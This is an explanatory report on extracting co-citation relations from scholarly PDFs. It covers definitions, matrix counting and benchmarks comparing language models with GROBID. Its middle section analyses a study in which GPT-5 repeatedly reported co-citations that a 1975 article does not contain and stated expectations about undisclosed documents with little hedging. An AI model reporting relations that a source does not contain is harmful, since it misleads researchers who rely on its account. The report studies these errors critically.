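# How reliably language models extract co-citation relations from scholarly PDFs, and why they report citations that are not there

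## What is a co-citation, and what does it take to read one from a PDF?

Two scholarly works are co-cited when a third work cites them both. If an article on the history of libraries lists a 1961 survey and a 1964 handbook among its sources, the survey and the handbook are co-cited, even if neither cites the other. Specialists in bibliometrics, the quantitative study of publications, treat co-citation as a sign that two works are related. They use it to map the structure of science and, less often, to recommend literature.

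Co-cited pairs traditionally came from citation indexes, databases that record which works cite which. Researchers now also ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to extract them from the full text of a PDF. The answers are sometimes wrong. In *Scaling In, Not Up?*, Simons (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 repeatedly reported co-citations that a 1975 article does not contain. Describing such errors exactly requires a stricter vocabulary than everyday academic usage offers.

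### Reference, citation, co-citation

OpenCitations lists four things the word "reference" can mean: the sign in the running text, the entry in the reference list, the act of citing, and the cited work. "Citation" is also used loosely, and Nicolaisen, in *Citation Analysis*, treats it as a synonym of "bibliographic reference". Gómez-Morales, in *Citations and Scientific Indexing*, quotes a classic distinction that separates the two by direction. When one paper points to another in a footnote, the first paper contains a reference and the second receives a citation.

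In this report, a reference is an entry in a document's bibliography or footnotes that points to another work. The citing document is the one whose references are being extracted. An in-text marker, such as [12], (Brandt 1964) or a footnote number, points from the running text to a reference.

Two authors introduced co-citation independently in 1973. Small (1973), in *Co‐citation in the scientific literature*, defined the co-citation frequency of two documents as the number of papers that cite both. Dividing it by the number of papers that cite at least one of the two gives a relative frequency between 0 and 1. Small counted co-citations by comparing the two documents' lists of citing papers in the Science Citation Index and counting the identical entries.

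Marshakova-Shaikevich (1973), in *System of Document Connections Based on References*, called the same relation "prospective coupling" and tried it on 8,380 publications about lasers. She chose the name to contrast it with an older measure, bibliographic coupling. Kessler (1963), in *Bibliographic coupling between scientific papers*, used that measure to sort papers into groups. In a companion paper, Kessler (1963) defined the unit of coupling as a single reference that two papers share.

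Co-citation, which links two works cited by the same paper, is easy to confuse with bibliographic coupling, which links two papers that cite the same work. The strength of a coupling is fixed once both papers are published, because their reference lists are then final. A work's co-citations can't be known when it is published, because they depend on later papers. One PDF is enough to establish a co-citation, while coupling requires the reference lists of two.

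### Together in the document or together in the passage

Small's definition looks only at whether a paper cites both works, not at where. Consider a short invented article with three references:

Librarians first counted papers by hand (Adler 1961; Brandt 1964), and few of them repeated the count. Indexes on magnetic tape later allowed the same work to be done in hours (Costa 1972).

All three works are in the article's reference list, so the article contains three document-level co-citations: Adler–Brandt, Adler–Costa and Brandt–Costa. Two works are co-cited at the passage level only if the article cites both in the same sentence, paragraph or footnote. If the passage is a paragraph, only Adler–Brandt qualifies. Every passage-level co-citation is also a document-level one.

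Colavizza, Boyack and colleagues (2017), in *The Closer the Better*, distinguish six levels of co-citation: journal, article, section, paragraph, sentence and bracket (both works are cited at the same spot in the text). A pair co-cited at one level is also co-cited at every higher level. In research articles published in four journals from 2010 to 2015, they found that co-cited papers are more similar at lower levels, which is the reason to want passage-level pairs. The papers' wording is more alike, they share more references and authors, and their publication dates are closer together.

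Such pairs are also much rarer. The counts below come from Colavizza and colleagues. The last column is the sentence count divided by the article count.

| Journal | Pairs in the same article | Same paragraph | Same sentence | Share in the same sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cell* | 2,501,398 | 362,295 | 105,984 | 4.2% |
| *European Journal of Operational Research* | 866,603 | 168,632 | 76,834 | 8.9% |
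| *Physics Letters B* | 1,515,834 | 415,076 | 210,694 | 13.9% |
| *Research Policy* | 570,127 | 59,077 | 23,079 | 4.0% |

These figures cover only cited articles in the Web of Science, a large citation index, and leave out markers in footnotes and captions. Within those limits, about 96% of the document-level pairs in *Cell* are not sentence-level pairs. Readers therefore cannot check a report that two works "are co-cited" unless it specifies the level.

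### Counting pairs with a matrix

A single matrix product counts the co-citations in a collection of documents. Let A be a matrix with a row for each citing document and a column for each work, where A_ik = 1 if document i cites work k, and 0 otherwise. Document 1 below is the invented article, and the other two are also invented.

| A | Adler | Brandt | Costa | Dahl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
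| Document 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The matrix of co-citation counts is C = AᵀA, where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged. To get the count for works j and k, C_jk = Σ_i A_ij A_ik, we multiply the two works' entries in each row and add the products. A row adds 1 if its document cites both works and 0 otherwise. For Adler and Brandt, the count is 1·1 + 1·1 + 0·1 = 2.

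| C = AᵀA | Adler | Brandt | Costa | Dahl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Brandt | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Costa | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Dahl | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table is symmetric, and its diagonal counts the documents that cite each work. Small's relative frequency for Adler and Brandt is 2/3, because two documents cite both and three cite at least one. Multiplying in the other order, AAᵀ, gives bibliographic coupling, the number of references two documents share. Documents 1 and 2 share two references, and Documents 2 and 3 share one. *StatCite* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two products to 189,101 articles in statistics and data science. About 1.02 million citation links among those articles give 4.43 million distinct co-cited pairs.

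C is a sum over documents, so it doesn't show which document each count came from. Brandt and Dahl have a count of 1, which comes from Document 3. If a language model reads Document 1 and reports that it co-cites Brandt and Dahl, the report is false, even though Document 3 does co-cite them. This error is a false relation, meaning a citation or co-citation that a model reports but the citing document does not contain.

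### From PDF to pair

Turning a PDF into a row of A and then into passage-level pairs takes six steps: recovering the text in reading order, finding the references, splitting them into fields, linking in-text markers to the references, identifying the work each reference denotes, and forming the pairs. Most problems arise in the early steps.

A PDF preserves the look of a page. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Mortezaagha, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) explains that it stores character shapes (glyphs) and their coordinates, but no logical reading order. Custom fonts can garble the characters, and a scanned article may hold no text until optical character recognition (OCR) turns the images into letters, as *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) describes. *Africa-Papers* (2026), an account of a corpus of academic papers, reports that traditional extractors also collapse multiple columns horizontally,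 interleaving their text. Suppose a two-column bibliography has "Adler, R. (1961)." above "Counting papers by hand." on the left, and "Costa, M. (1972)." above "Indexes on tape." on the right. Read straight across, it becomes "Adler, R. (1961). Costa, M. (1972). Counting papers by hand. Indexes on tape." Every word is correct, but a program could easily credit Costa with Adler's title.

GROBID, a widely used open-source program that turns scholarly PDFs into structured text and references, addresses the problem by keeping the layout. Its PDF reader detects columns, restores the order of text blocks, and records the position, font and style of each token (a word or similar small unit). A first model then labels every line as part of the header, body, footnotes, bibliography or another zone, and further models work inside the zones. These are sequence-labelling models, which assign a label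 to each token in a sequence. Because one model's output feeds the next, a line assigned to the wrong zone can cause errors in all the later steps. GROBID's developers train each model on deliberately imperfect input so that it can recover from some of these mistakes.

Zhu, Colavizza and Romanello (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Reference Extraction and Parsing*, distinguish extraction, which detects where each reference begins and ends, from parsing, which recovers its author, title, year and other fields. Both tasks are fairly easy with a bibliography at the end of an article, because it contains only references. But articles in law and the humanities mostly put their references in footnotes. Foppiano and Boulanger (2026), in *Digging Up Citations*, annotated 96 articles from such fields and found footnotes containing commentary, biographical details, complete references,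 pointers to earlier notes, and mixtures of these in any order.

Pointers such as "ibid.", which stands for the work cited just before, make co-citations especially hard to extract. Suppose footnote 12 reads "Adler 1961" and footnote 13 reads "Ibid., p. 40; see also Costa 1972". Footnote 13 co-cites Adler and Costa without naming Adler. If the extractor has lost footnote 12, it links "ibid." to an earlier work and produces a false pair that looks normal. German scholarship uses similar pointers, "Ebd." and "a.a.O.". Zhu and colleagues leave these strings unresolved in their benchmark, and Foppiano and Boulanger describe resolving such cross-references as a largely open problem. A system can therefore score well at extracting references from footnotes without identifying the works these short forms refer to.

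Passage-level pairs require the in-text markers, while document-level pairs do not. A marker such as "[3–6]" prints only two numbers but stands for four references. GROBID's *Introduction* counts a marker as successfully resolved only if the program both identifies it and attaches it to the right full reference. Passage-level pairs also require correct passage boundaries. Colavizza and colleagues took their sections and paragraphs from tags in the publisher's XML, which marks them explicitly, and needed an algorithm only for the sentences. Someone who starts from a PDF must first reconstruct the paragraphs.

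The next step is to decide which references are to the same work. "Adler, R., 1961" in one list and "Adler, Ruth (1961)" in another may or may not match, and counts across documents depend on the answer. Colavizza and colleagues required the first author's name, the year, the volume and the first page to agree. Such a strict rule avoids false matches but loses a reference with one mistyped digit.

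Forming the pairs is then simple arithmetic, but it multiplies earlier errors. A document with n references has n(n−1)/2 document-level pairs. The articles from *Cell* average about 49 references. A list of that length gives 1,176 pairs, and adding one false reference creates 49 false pairs.

### What a language model does with the task

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece. Its context window is the most text it can take in at once, including the document and the instructions. Besides the document, the model can draw on its training memory, meaning whatever it learned in training, possibly including which works scholars tend to cite together.

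A user can give such a model an article and ask for the co-cited pairs in one step, which hides the intermediate results. Researchers often split the task into steps instead. Zhu and colleagues used a separate program to convert each PDF to plain text, including footnotes, and then asked the models for references under a schema, a fixed list of output fields. The models never saw the page, and the text they received contained any mistakes the program had made in the reading order. Simons instead gave GPT-5 the PDFs themselves.

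The most important difference here between GROBID and a language model is the source of their output. GROBID labels tokens in the extracted text. It can split a reference in the wrong place or miss it, but the names it returns come from that text, unless the user switches on the optional lookup in an outside database. A language model generates its answer and can write a name that the document never contained. It is also hard to tell whether the model drew on the document or on its training data. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their test documents are public and may have been in the models' training data, though they see no sign that any model was trained on the benchmark's own document–reference pairs.

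### Precision, recall and four kinds of error

Extraction quality is usually measured by precision, the share of reported items that are correct, and recall, the share of true items that the system reports. On four articles from law and the humanities, Foppiano and Boulanger measured a precision of 0.89 to 0.94 for GROBID's default configuration, depending on the field, but a recall of 0.21 to 0.27. The program correctly parsed the few references it recognised but missed most of the others. The usual summary figure, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it falls when either is low.

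A system can score lower on pairs than on references, because it gets a pair right only if it gets both references right. If it finds 45 of a document's 50 references and invents none, its recall is 0.90 for references but 0.81 for document-level pairs (990 of 1,225). If it instead lists 50 references of which 5 are false, its precision is also 0.90 for references and 0.81 for pairs.

Neither number shows what sort of mistake the system made. Four sorts occur around citations, and different evidence exposes each.

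- The work does not exist. This is a non-existent reference, and a search of catalogues and citation indexes will usually turn up nothing. An extractor is not always to blame for one: if the PDF itself lists a work that nobody ever published, copying the entry is correct extraction.
- The work exists, but the document does not cite it. Dahl in Document 1 is such a case. A search confirms that Dahl's work is real, which settles nothing; only the references of Document 1 can.
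- The document cites both works, but not together. "Adler and Costa share a paragraph" is false of the invented article, although both names are in its reference list. The mistake can arise only at passage level, since at document level two listed works are co-cited by definition.
- The document cites the work for a claim that the work does not support. Here the relation is real and the fault lies in the argument, so a checker has to read the cited work as well.

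Much of the public discussion of language models and citations is about works that do not exist. A model extracting co-citations from a supplied PDF can make two other errors. It can report a real work that the document does not cite, or it can pair two works that the document cites but does not cite together. Checking only that the works exist can miss both errors.

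## What happened when GPT-5 was asked about co-citations in a 1975 article?

The clearest documented case of a language model misreporting co-citations comes from a study on another subject. Simons studied whether GPT-5 could help with citation context analysis, which examines what a citation does in the passage where it appears, such as supplying a method or disputing a result. Most automated work in this field sorts large numbers of citations into categories, but Simons had the model produce many competing readings of a single footnote. He discusses co-citation only in two sentences of the results and a note to the conclusion.

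### The footnote

The footnote is number 6 in Chubin and Moitra's 1975 article in *Social Studies of Science*. In it, they credit Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, with introducing the distinction between references and citations in a 1970 chapter. They add that Gilbert and Woolgar "reiterated" the distinction in 1974, and say they will relax it until they report their findings. Because the footnote cites both works, it is a passage-level co-citation of Price with Gilbert and Woolgar, counting the footnote as the passage.

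In 1977, Gilbert used the note to argue that readers cannot be expected to agree on a citation's function. The note looks like routine attribution, but he and Woolgar had defined the two terms without crediting Price at that point in their text. A reader who knows this could take "introduced" and "reiterated" as a veiled rebuke. Simons turned Gilbert's reasoning into a two-stage procedure for GPT-5.

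### Predictions made without the documents

In the first stage, the model received only the text of the footnote, with the bibliographic details cut down to names and years. It had to classify the citations using Chubin and Moitra's six-category scheme. It also had to write down what it expected to find in the two cited works, including which works they would cite. Simons ran this stage 30 times.

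In 29 of the 30 runs, GPT-5 predicted that Gilbert and Woolgar cite Price. Simons searched GPT-5's notes from these runs for three phrases and found "expected to" cite or reference 27 times, "likely to" twice and "may" never. The prediction was half right, because Gilbert and Woolgar do cite Price's chapter, but for other points rather than for the distinction. One of those points is an index of how recent a paper's references are.

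The model therefore described a citation in a document it had not been given, with little hedging. But the phrase counts are weak evidence of overconfidence. The task was to state expectations, so "expected to" may echo the instruction, and a search for three phrases misses words such as "might" and "probably". The counts also cover only predicted citations. Simons did not count these phrases for the co-citations that the model later reported from the PDFs, and writes only that the model "repeatedly asserted" them.

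### The second stage

A new instance of GPT-5 then received a first-stage output and three full-text PDFs totaling 55 printed pages: the article by Chubin and Moitra, Price's chapter, and the article by Gilbert and Woolgar. Simons randomly selected 15 of the 30 first-stage outputs and ran each once with each of six versions of the prompt, for a total of 90 runs. He used gpt-5-2025-08-07 with high reasoning effort. The temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is, was 1.0, so answers could differ between runs.

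The six versions combined two base prompts with three framings. The one-step prompt asked directly for five hypotheses about what the footnote might be doing. The four-step prompt asked for the same five hypotheses, but only after three intermediate tasks:

1. Check the first-stage expectations against the cited works.
2. List up to five wordings in the footnote that might carry a further meaning.
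3. Describe the footnote's place in the whole article, including where it stands, whether its sources recur, and which other sources they appear with.

One framing added nothing to the prompt, another added examples of hidden meanings that Simons thought suited the footnote, and the third added examples that he thought suited it badly. Only the four-step prompt, used in 45 of the 90 runs, asked about co-citation patterns.

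### The false pairs

In the third task, GPT-5 repeatedly answered that Chubin and Moitra co-cite Price with "other bibliometric sources such as Merton, Cole and Cole, and MacRae". Simons found that only MacRae was correct. GPT-5 found the true pair but added at least two false ones, so the failure Simons describes is one of precision, not recall. The words "such as" leave open whether it named others.

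Simons does not report how many runs contained the error, though he gives exact figures for other behaviour in the same 45 runs. His word "repeatedly" could mean a handful of runs or all of them, so readers can't calculate precision from it. One of the three names in his sentence is correct, but the 45 answers may have contained those names in very different proportions.

It is also unclear what Simons counted as a co-citation. He writes that Price is "properly co-cited only with MacRae elsewhere in the paper", but does not define "properly". He can hardly mean that any two sources cited in the same paper are co-cited, since "elsewhere in the paper" would then make no sense. He must have meant sources cited together in a smaller unit, probably a footnote or a sentence. The question in the prompt, whether the sources in footnote 6 are "clustered with particular other sources", did not specify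 a unit either. If the model took a whole section as a cluster while Simons looked for a shared footnote, some of the disagreement would be about what counts as a co-citation.

Simons also names the cited authors without specifying which works are cited. By his count, Chubin and Moitra cite Price four times outside footnote 6, for three different works, so the correct pair with MacRae may involve the 1970 chapter or another of Price's publications. Anyone repeating the test would need to list each cited work and the footnote in which it appears.

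The most important open question is whether Chubin and Moitra cite Merton or Cole and Cole at all, which cannot be determined from Simons's paper. If their article cites these authors, but never in the same passage as Price, the model got only the pairing wrong. If it does not cite them, the model added works to the article's references, and the names came from its training data or from one of the other two PDFs.

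Both errors are plausible. Merton and the Coles were prominent in the sociology of science, so a 1975 article on counting citations could easily cite them, and a model could just as easily report that it did when it did not. The only way to tell which error occurred is to check the article's footnotes. Until someone reports what they contain, the case shows that GPT-5 reported pairings the article does not make, but not whether the citations themselves are missing.

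### Correct answers in the same runs

Unreadable PDFs are an unlikely cause. Simons describes GPT-5 as strikingly competent at basic PDF parsing and passage retrieval, but lists tracking co-citations "across long texts and footnotes" among the more fragile operations. In many of its hypotheses, the model quoted the footnote and connected it to other parts of the article, often with page numbers.

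GPT-5 also did well on a different question about citations. In 41 of the 45 four-step runs, it pointed out that Gilbert and Woolgar do not cite Price when they define the distinction, and it often added that they cite him nearby for other things. To get this right, the model had to depart from the first-stage prediction it had received as input. It also had to distinguish between an article citing a work and citing it for a particular point, which are easy to confuse.

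The two questions were asked in very different ways. For the expectation check, the model had to give one label for whether the expected citation was present ("yes", "no" or "not applicable") and another for whether it served the expected purpose. The model had to support each label with a quotation or a page or section reference. The prompt also included instructions for recording a citation that is present but serves another purpose, which is what the model found.

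The co-citation question was open-ended and leading. It asked whether the sources were clustered in a way that "suggests deeper interpretive significance", and what that significance might be. The answer went into a required text field, which the schema described as holding groupings "and their deeper significance". The model could have written that there was no such grouping, but the field's description didn't mention that option. The prompt told the model to ground all its claims in this step in explicit textual cues, but didn't ask for the passage in which two works appear together.

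This difference plausibly contributed to the error. A request to interpret groupings implies that there are some, and a required text field encourages the model to supply them. The study did not test this, because Simons never asked the same question in both forms.

Some of Simons's other results support the inference. One framing gave the example of references that point students to introductory material. Footnote 6 was described as a pointer for students in 8 of the 150 hypotheses written under that framing and in none of the other 300, so a suggestion in the prompt could produce a reading that was otherwise absent. Fifteen of the 45 runs that answered the co-citation question used the same framing, which also mentioned that "a cluster of citations can lend borrowed authority". Simons does not report whether the false pairs were more common in those runs. The footnote results concern interpretations,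 however, and a model that adopts a suggested interpretation will not necessarily invent a fact.

Another result counts against the inference. In the same step, GPT-5 also had to say whether the sources in footnote 6 recur in the article. This question was open too, and its answer also went into a required text field. Yet the model repeatedly answered that Price recurs and that Gilbert and Woolgar do not, which Simons found consistent with the article. An open question is therefore not enough to explain the error. The table compares the three tasks.

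| | Check of the expected citation | Recurrence | Co-citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document to search | Gilbert and Woolgar | Chubin and Moitra | Chubin and Moitra |
| Works to look for | Price, named in advance | Price, and Gilbert and Woolgar, named in advance | Any work that appears with them |
| Form of the answer | Fixed labels and a justification | Free text | Free text |
| Evidence required | A quotation or a page or section reference | Explicit textual cues | Explicit textual cues |
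| Result | Correct in 41 of 45 runs | Repeatedly correct, no count | Repeatedly wrong, no count |

The tasks differ in what the model had to find as well as in the form of the answer. For recurrence, it could search for names it already had, but for co-citation it had to find each citation of Price and list only the other works cited in the same passage. That search is harder and might fail however the question is worded. A direct test of the wording would be to ask about the same pair twice, once with an open question about groupings and once with "Does any footnote cite both Price and Merton? If so, quote it."

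Simons also reprints a conversation in which he uploaded the works by Price and by Gilbert and Woolgar to ChatGPT and asked whether Gilbert and Woolgar should have credited Price. ChatGPT set the two definitions side by side and correctly noted that Gilbert and Woolgar cite the 1970 chapter in the same section. This is another good answer to a question about one named relation, but it is not independent evidence, because Simons had been revising his draft in the same conversation and ChatGPT had already mentioned the missing credit in earlier replies.

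### One article, one model, one reader

Simons lists most of the study's limits himself. The study covers a single, well-known case. He did all the close reading and coding alone, and he did not compare GPT-5 with any other model. The version he used dates from August 2025, so the result may not hold for later ones.

The main limitation of the co-citation test is that it used a single article. In all 45 runs, GPT-5 answered nearly the same question about that article, using 15 first-stage outputs three times each. Simons did not count the errors. A count could show how consistently GPT-5 errs on this article, but not how often it errs on others. Repetition also doesn't make the false pairs more credible, since an error that recurs in most runs would survive a majority vote. The article may also be unusually hard, because footnote 6 mixes bibliographic details with commentary. A recent paper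 with numbered markers and a separate bibliography might be easier.

The study's purpose explains many of the gaps. Simons was interested in the range of readings the model could generate, and treated its intermediate answers as rough indications of how it arrived at those readings. He had no reason to list every co-cited pair in the article, which measuring precision and recall requires. He noticed the false pairs because he was reading the article closely for another reason.

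The paper, dated February 2026, appears to have no journal version so far, and Simons has apparently not released the model's outputs. His supplement prints both second-stage prompts in full, so others can repeat the experiment, but it omits the 45 answers about co-citation, so readers cannot recount the errors or see which works the model named. Simons supports leaving the final judgement to human readers by citing a related book chapter on the wider method, Simons, Arnaout and Gurevych (2026), in *Reconstructive citation context analysis using large language models*.

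Simons, Zichert and Wüthrich give similar advice in their survey *Large language models for history, philosophy, and sociology of science*. They warn that model outputs often sound more certain than the sources allow. They recommend varying the prompt to see whether an answer holds, and treating it as provisional until close reading or other evidence confirms it. For these pairs, close reading means finding the footnote in which Chubin and Moitra cite both works. Varying the prompt would help only if the false pairs disappeared under some wordings, and Simons does not report whether they did.

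## How accurately are references extracted from PDFs?

GPT-5's false pairs all come from one article, but researchers have tested an earlier step, extracting the references, on hundreds of documents. The better language models find nearly all the references in an English bibliography but miss many in German footnotes, where GROBID does even worse. These tests measure how well references are extracted, not co-citations, and none shows how often a model invents a reference.

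### From page to reference list

Once GROBID's first model has located the bibliography, a second model divides it into separate references, and a third labels the words in each reference as author, title, journal, date and so on. Smaller models then split the names and dates into their parts. GROBID also keeps layout information, such as hanging indents, which can show where a new reference starts even if the punctuation doesn't.

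A language model works from a prompt instead. Zhu and colleagues gave their models the converted text, short instructions, the schema and one or two sample references. The models had to answer only in JSON, a standard format for structured data. A model that has seen many citation styles can often recognise a reference in an unfamiliar style, but it can only guess at what the converter lost.

Besides mixing up columns, conversion can cut a reference in two at a page or column break. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, built a step to rejoin the halves. They also warn that OCR leaves small errors in author names, page numbers and identifiers, which often distinguish one work from another. Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of metadata manipulations*, note that headers and footers sometimes end up in the middle of a reference. Suppose a page ends with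 "Brandt, K. (1964). A handbook of", and the next page has the running head "Journal of Library History" above "library statistics". The converted text then credits Brandt with "A handbook of Journal of Library History library statistics". A program may also split this into two incorrect references.

GROBID reads the layout itself but loses references too. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of non-existent references in computational linguistics papers, reports that when a reference list runs over several pages, GROBID frequently misses the references on the later pages. Besançon and colleagues saw it skip whole groups of references at the beginning, middle or end of a list. Such losses are systematic, since losing the last page of an alphabetical bibliography always removes the authors at the end of the alphabet.

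### Language models and GROBID on the same documents

In March 2026, Zhu and colleagues compared GROBID with seven open-weight language models, meaning models that anyone can download. They used three datasets:

- CEX contains 112 English journal articles from 27 subject areas, with 5,160 references.
- EXCITE contains 351 papers from the social sciences and humanities, with 10,171 references. Of these papers, 251 are in German and 100 in English.
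- LinkedBooks supplied 1,194 separate references from works on the history of Venice, 72% of them in Italian. Because it has no full documents, it tests only parsing.

The table gives F1 scores for GROBID and four of the models, leaving out three smaller versions of Qwen. "End-to-end" means a system had to both find the references in a document and split them into fields. GROBID has no score for extraction alone because it cannot run that step separately.

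| Task and dataset | GROBID | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Mistral-Small-3.2 | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, CEX | – | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Extraction, EXCITE | – | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Parsing, CEX | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Parsing, EXCITE | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Parsing, LinkedBooks | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| End-to-end, CEX | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
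| End-to-end, EXCITE | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

Extraction was the easiest task. All the models except Gemma scored at least 0.94 on CEX, and even the smallest Qwen model reached 0.96. Parsing the references into fields was harder. Mistral found almost every reference in CEX when it only had to copy them out, but its score fell to 0.61 when it had to find and parse them in one pass.

GROBID beat every language model on CEX, partly because Zhu and colleagues used a version of it trained on closely related data. On EXCITE, which includes German texts and footnotes, the best language models did much better than GROBID.

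Co-cited pairs can be formed from imperfect records as long as the cited works can be identified. A wrong issue number lowers the end-to-end score but rarely prevents identification, whereas a wrong author or title often does. The share of references good enough for pairing is therefore probably between the extraction score and the end-to-end score.

Some of the reported F1 scores are lower than both the precision and the recall. For DeepSeek's extraction on EXCITE, F1 is 0.931, while precision and recall are 0.947 and 0.933. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it should lie between them. The reported F1 scores are therefore probably averages over documents, which would give a paper with five references the same weight as one with a hundred.

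The models date from 2025 and are weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Newer models would probably parse more accurately, but if they receive converted text, they face the same conversion losses. Li and colleagues tested newer systems, including GPT-5.5 Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but scored their judgments of whether references are real, not their extraction accuracy.

### Footnotes and broken output

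Zhu and colleagues also broke down the EXCITE results by language and by where the references appear. The table again shows F1.

| References in EXCITE | Documents | Extraction, DeepSeek | Extraction, Qwen 32B | End-to-end, GROBID | End-to-end, DeepSeek | End-to-end, Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, bibliography | 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| German, bibliography | 219 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
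| German, footnotes only | 20 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| German, both | 12 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

The two footnote rows cover only 32 documents, but every system did worse on them than on German bibliographies. The language models did better than GROBID on the papers with footnotes only. On the papers with both footnotes and a bibliography, GROBID scored 0.45, ahead of Qwen 32B, Gemma (0.30) and Mistral (0.19), and only DeepSeek did better. Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that language models are consistently more robust than GROBID in footnote-heavy documents therefore holds only for the first group.

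Many of these errors were omissions, which remove true co-citation pairs but don't create false ones. On the papers with both kinds of references, DeepSeek's extraction had a precision of 0.81 but a recall of only 0.46.

An experiment by Foppiano and Boulanger shows that GROBID loses many footnote references at its first stage, which divides pages into zones. They retrained only the model for that stage, using their annotated articles, which contain more than 7,600 references. On four test articles, recall rose from 0.23 to 0.60 for author surnames and from 0.21 to 0.71 for dates. For journal titles, recall rose from 0.27 to 0.73, but the reported F1 of 0.66 implies that precision fell from at least 0.89 to about 0.60.

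A language model can find the references and still score nothing if its JSON is broken or incomplete. When this happened, Zhu and colleagues tried once more before counting a failure. DeepSeek's online service often cut off long answers, which they blame for many of its errors on CEX. Every system had difficulty with the neuroscience articles, which had about 75 references each, though there were only four of these articles. In the end-to-end test on EXCITE, the largest Qwen model failed 4 times, the smallest 34 times, and GROBID 41 times.

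Broken output is easy to notice because a program that reads the JSON reports an error, but a false reference that looks plausible triggers no warning.

### Parsing references that have already been found

Two studies tested parsing alone. The smaller, *Citation Parsing and Analysis with Language Models* (sarin and Alperin, 2025), tested eleven open-weight models on labeling 2,000 references. GROBID got the article title right for 67% of the references and the first author's surname for 85%. Even the weakest language model beat GROBID on titles by almost nine percentage points, and all but two beat it on surnames. Searching for the references in Crossref, a large citation index, returned the right title for only 44%.

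*RenoBench* (sarin, Alperin and colleagues, 2026), the larger study, used 10,000 references in eight languages, mainly English, Portuguese and Spanish. GROBID recovered the year for 98% of them, more than any language model. But it recovered the title for only 65% and the surname for 72%, compared with 94% and 96% for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model. Surnames had to match exactly, so the double surnames common in Spanish and Portuguese may have lowered GROBID's surname score. Larger models were not always better. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) recovered 85% of titles, while a version with 0.6 billion, given extra training on citations, recovered 93%.

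GROBID does much better in its developers' own tests. *Benchmarking biorXiv* reports a title recall of 94% on 2,000 biology preprints, again allowing for small differences. GROBID's accuracy evidently depends a great deal on the collection.

Neither parsing study tested the hardest part of the problem, which is finding the references in a converted PDF. Both used a language model to find them, then kept only those that closely matched an entry in the publisher's data. The tests therefore excluded any reference that the model missed or the converter badly garbled. As sarin and Alperin acknowledge, they did not measure how accurately the model found references.

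*eSciBench* (Tremblay Taillon and Langlais, 2026) tested 13 extraction programs on 100 whole articles from science and engineering, 1,949 pages in all. Besides references, the task included authors, affiliations, tables and equations. Some programs did well overall, but the paper concludes that extracting information from scientific articles is "far from a solved problem".

### Why the scores are not fabrication rates

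A precision of 0.95 does not mean that a model invented 5% of its references. The true share can be higher or lower.

It can be higher because many tests use fuzzy matching, which gives credit for references that are nearly right. A common measure starts from the edit distance d, the number of single-character changes that turn one string into the other. The similarity is 1 − d/L, where L is the length of the longer string. Consider these two invented references:

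- Adler, R. (1961). Counting papers by hand.
- Adler, R. (1964). Counting readers by hand.

The two references describe different works, but four character changes turn one into the other. The longer one has 43 characters, so their similarity is 1 − 4/43, or about 0.91. Zhu and colleagues pair each true reference with the most similar one in the output, however low the similarity, and use the similarity as partial credit. A model that leaves out the 1961 work and invents the 1964 one can therefore get most of the credit for a correct answer.

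A program can also invent less than its score suggests. If it splits the first reference into "Adler, R. (1961)." and "Counting papers by hand.", only one piece can be paired with the true reference, and the other counts as a false positive, just as an invented reference would. The answer key may also be incomplete. When Sarin and colleagues reviewed 330 apparent errors in RenoBench, they found that the models had been right in 92% of the cases involving the year and 72% of those involving the title. They therefore consider precision unreliable on their data. GROBID's *Benchmarking* gives a similar warning about the publishers' files that its developers use as answer keys, and advises readers to treat the scores as relative indications.

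Measured accuracy can depend as much on the matching rule as on the system. In GROBID's *Benchmarking PubMed Central*, the program extracted 85,510 references from 1,943 biomedical articles. Its precision for whole references was 45% when fields had to match exactly and 65% when small differences were allowed. Yet 73,995 of the references, or 87%, could be matched to some entry in the publishers' files. The other 11,515 may be badly split references, references missing from the publisher's file, or text that is not a reference, but the benchmark doesn't separate these cases.

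None of the benchmarks discussed here counts invented references separately. Zhu and colleagues sort errors into minor, major and structural ones, with no category for references absent from the document. In both parsing studies, the researchers checked whether each string from the language model appeared in the article and dropped those that did not. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of citations in court judgments, likewise gives citation scores only for output that has passed a hallucination filter. Filtering makes sense when the aim is a clean dataset, but it removes the errors that a fabrication rate would count.

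Besançon and colleagues come closest to a separate count, in a study of GROBID. They took 3,132 articles from one journal and compared the last reference GROBID extracted from each with the list the publisher had registered. In 173 cases (5.5%), the last item matched nothing on the list, and they concluded that GROBID had created it. In some cases it was an author's biography printed just below the bibliography. This rate doesn't apply to references in general, because they checked only the last item in each list, where stray text is especially likely. They call these items "hallucinated references", but a biography is text from the PDF, and a reader would spot the mistake at once.

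### What reference errors do to pairs

Each reference belongs to many pairs, so a single extraction error affects many of them. In a document with 30 references, and therefore 435 document-level pairs, an invented reference adds 30 false pairs. Mistaking one of the 30 for a different work removes 29 true pairs and adds 29 false ones.

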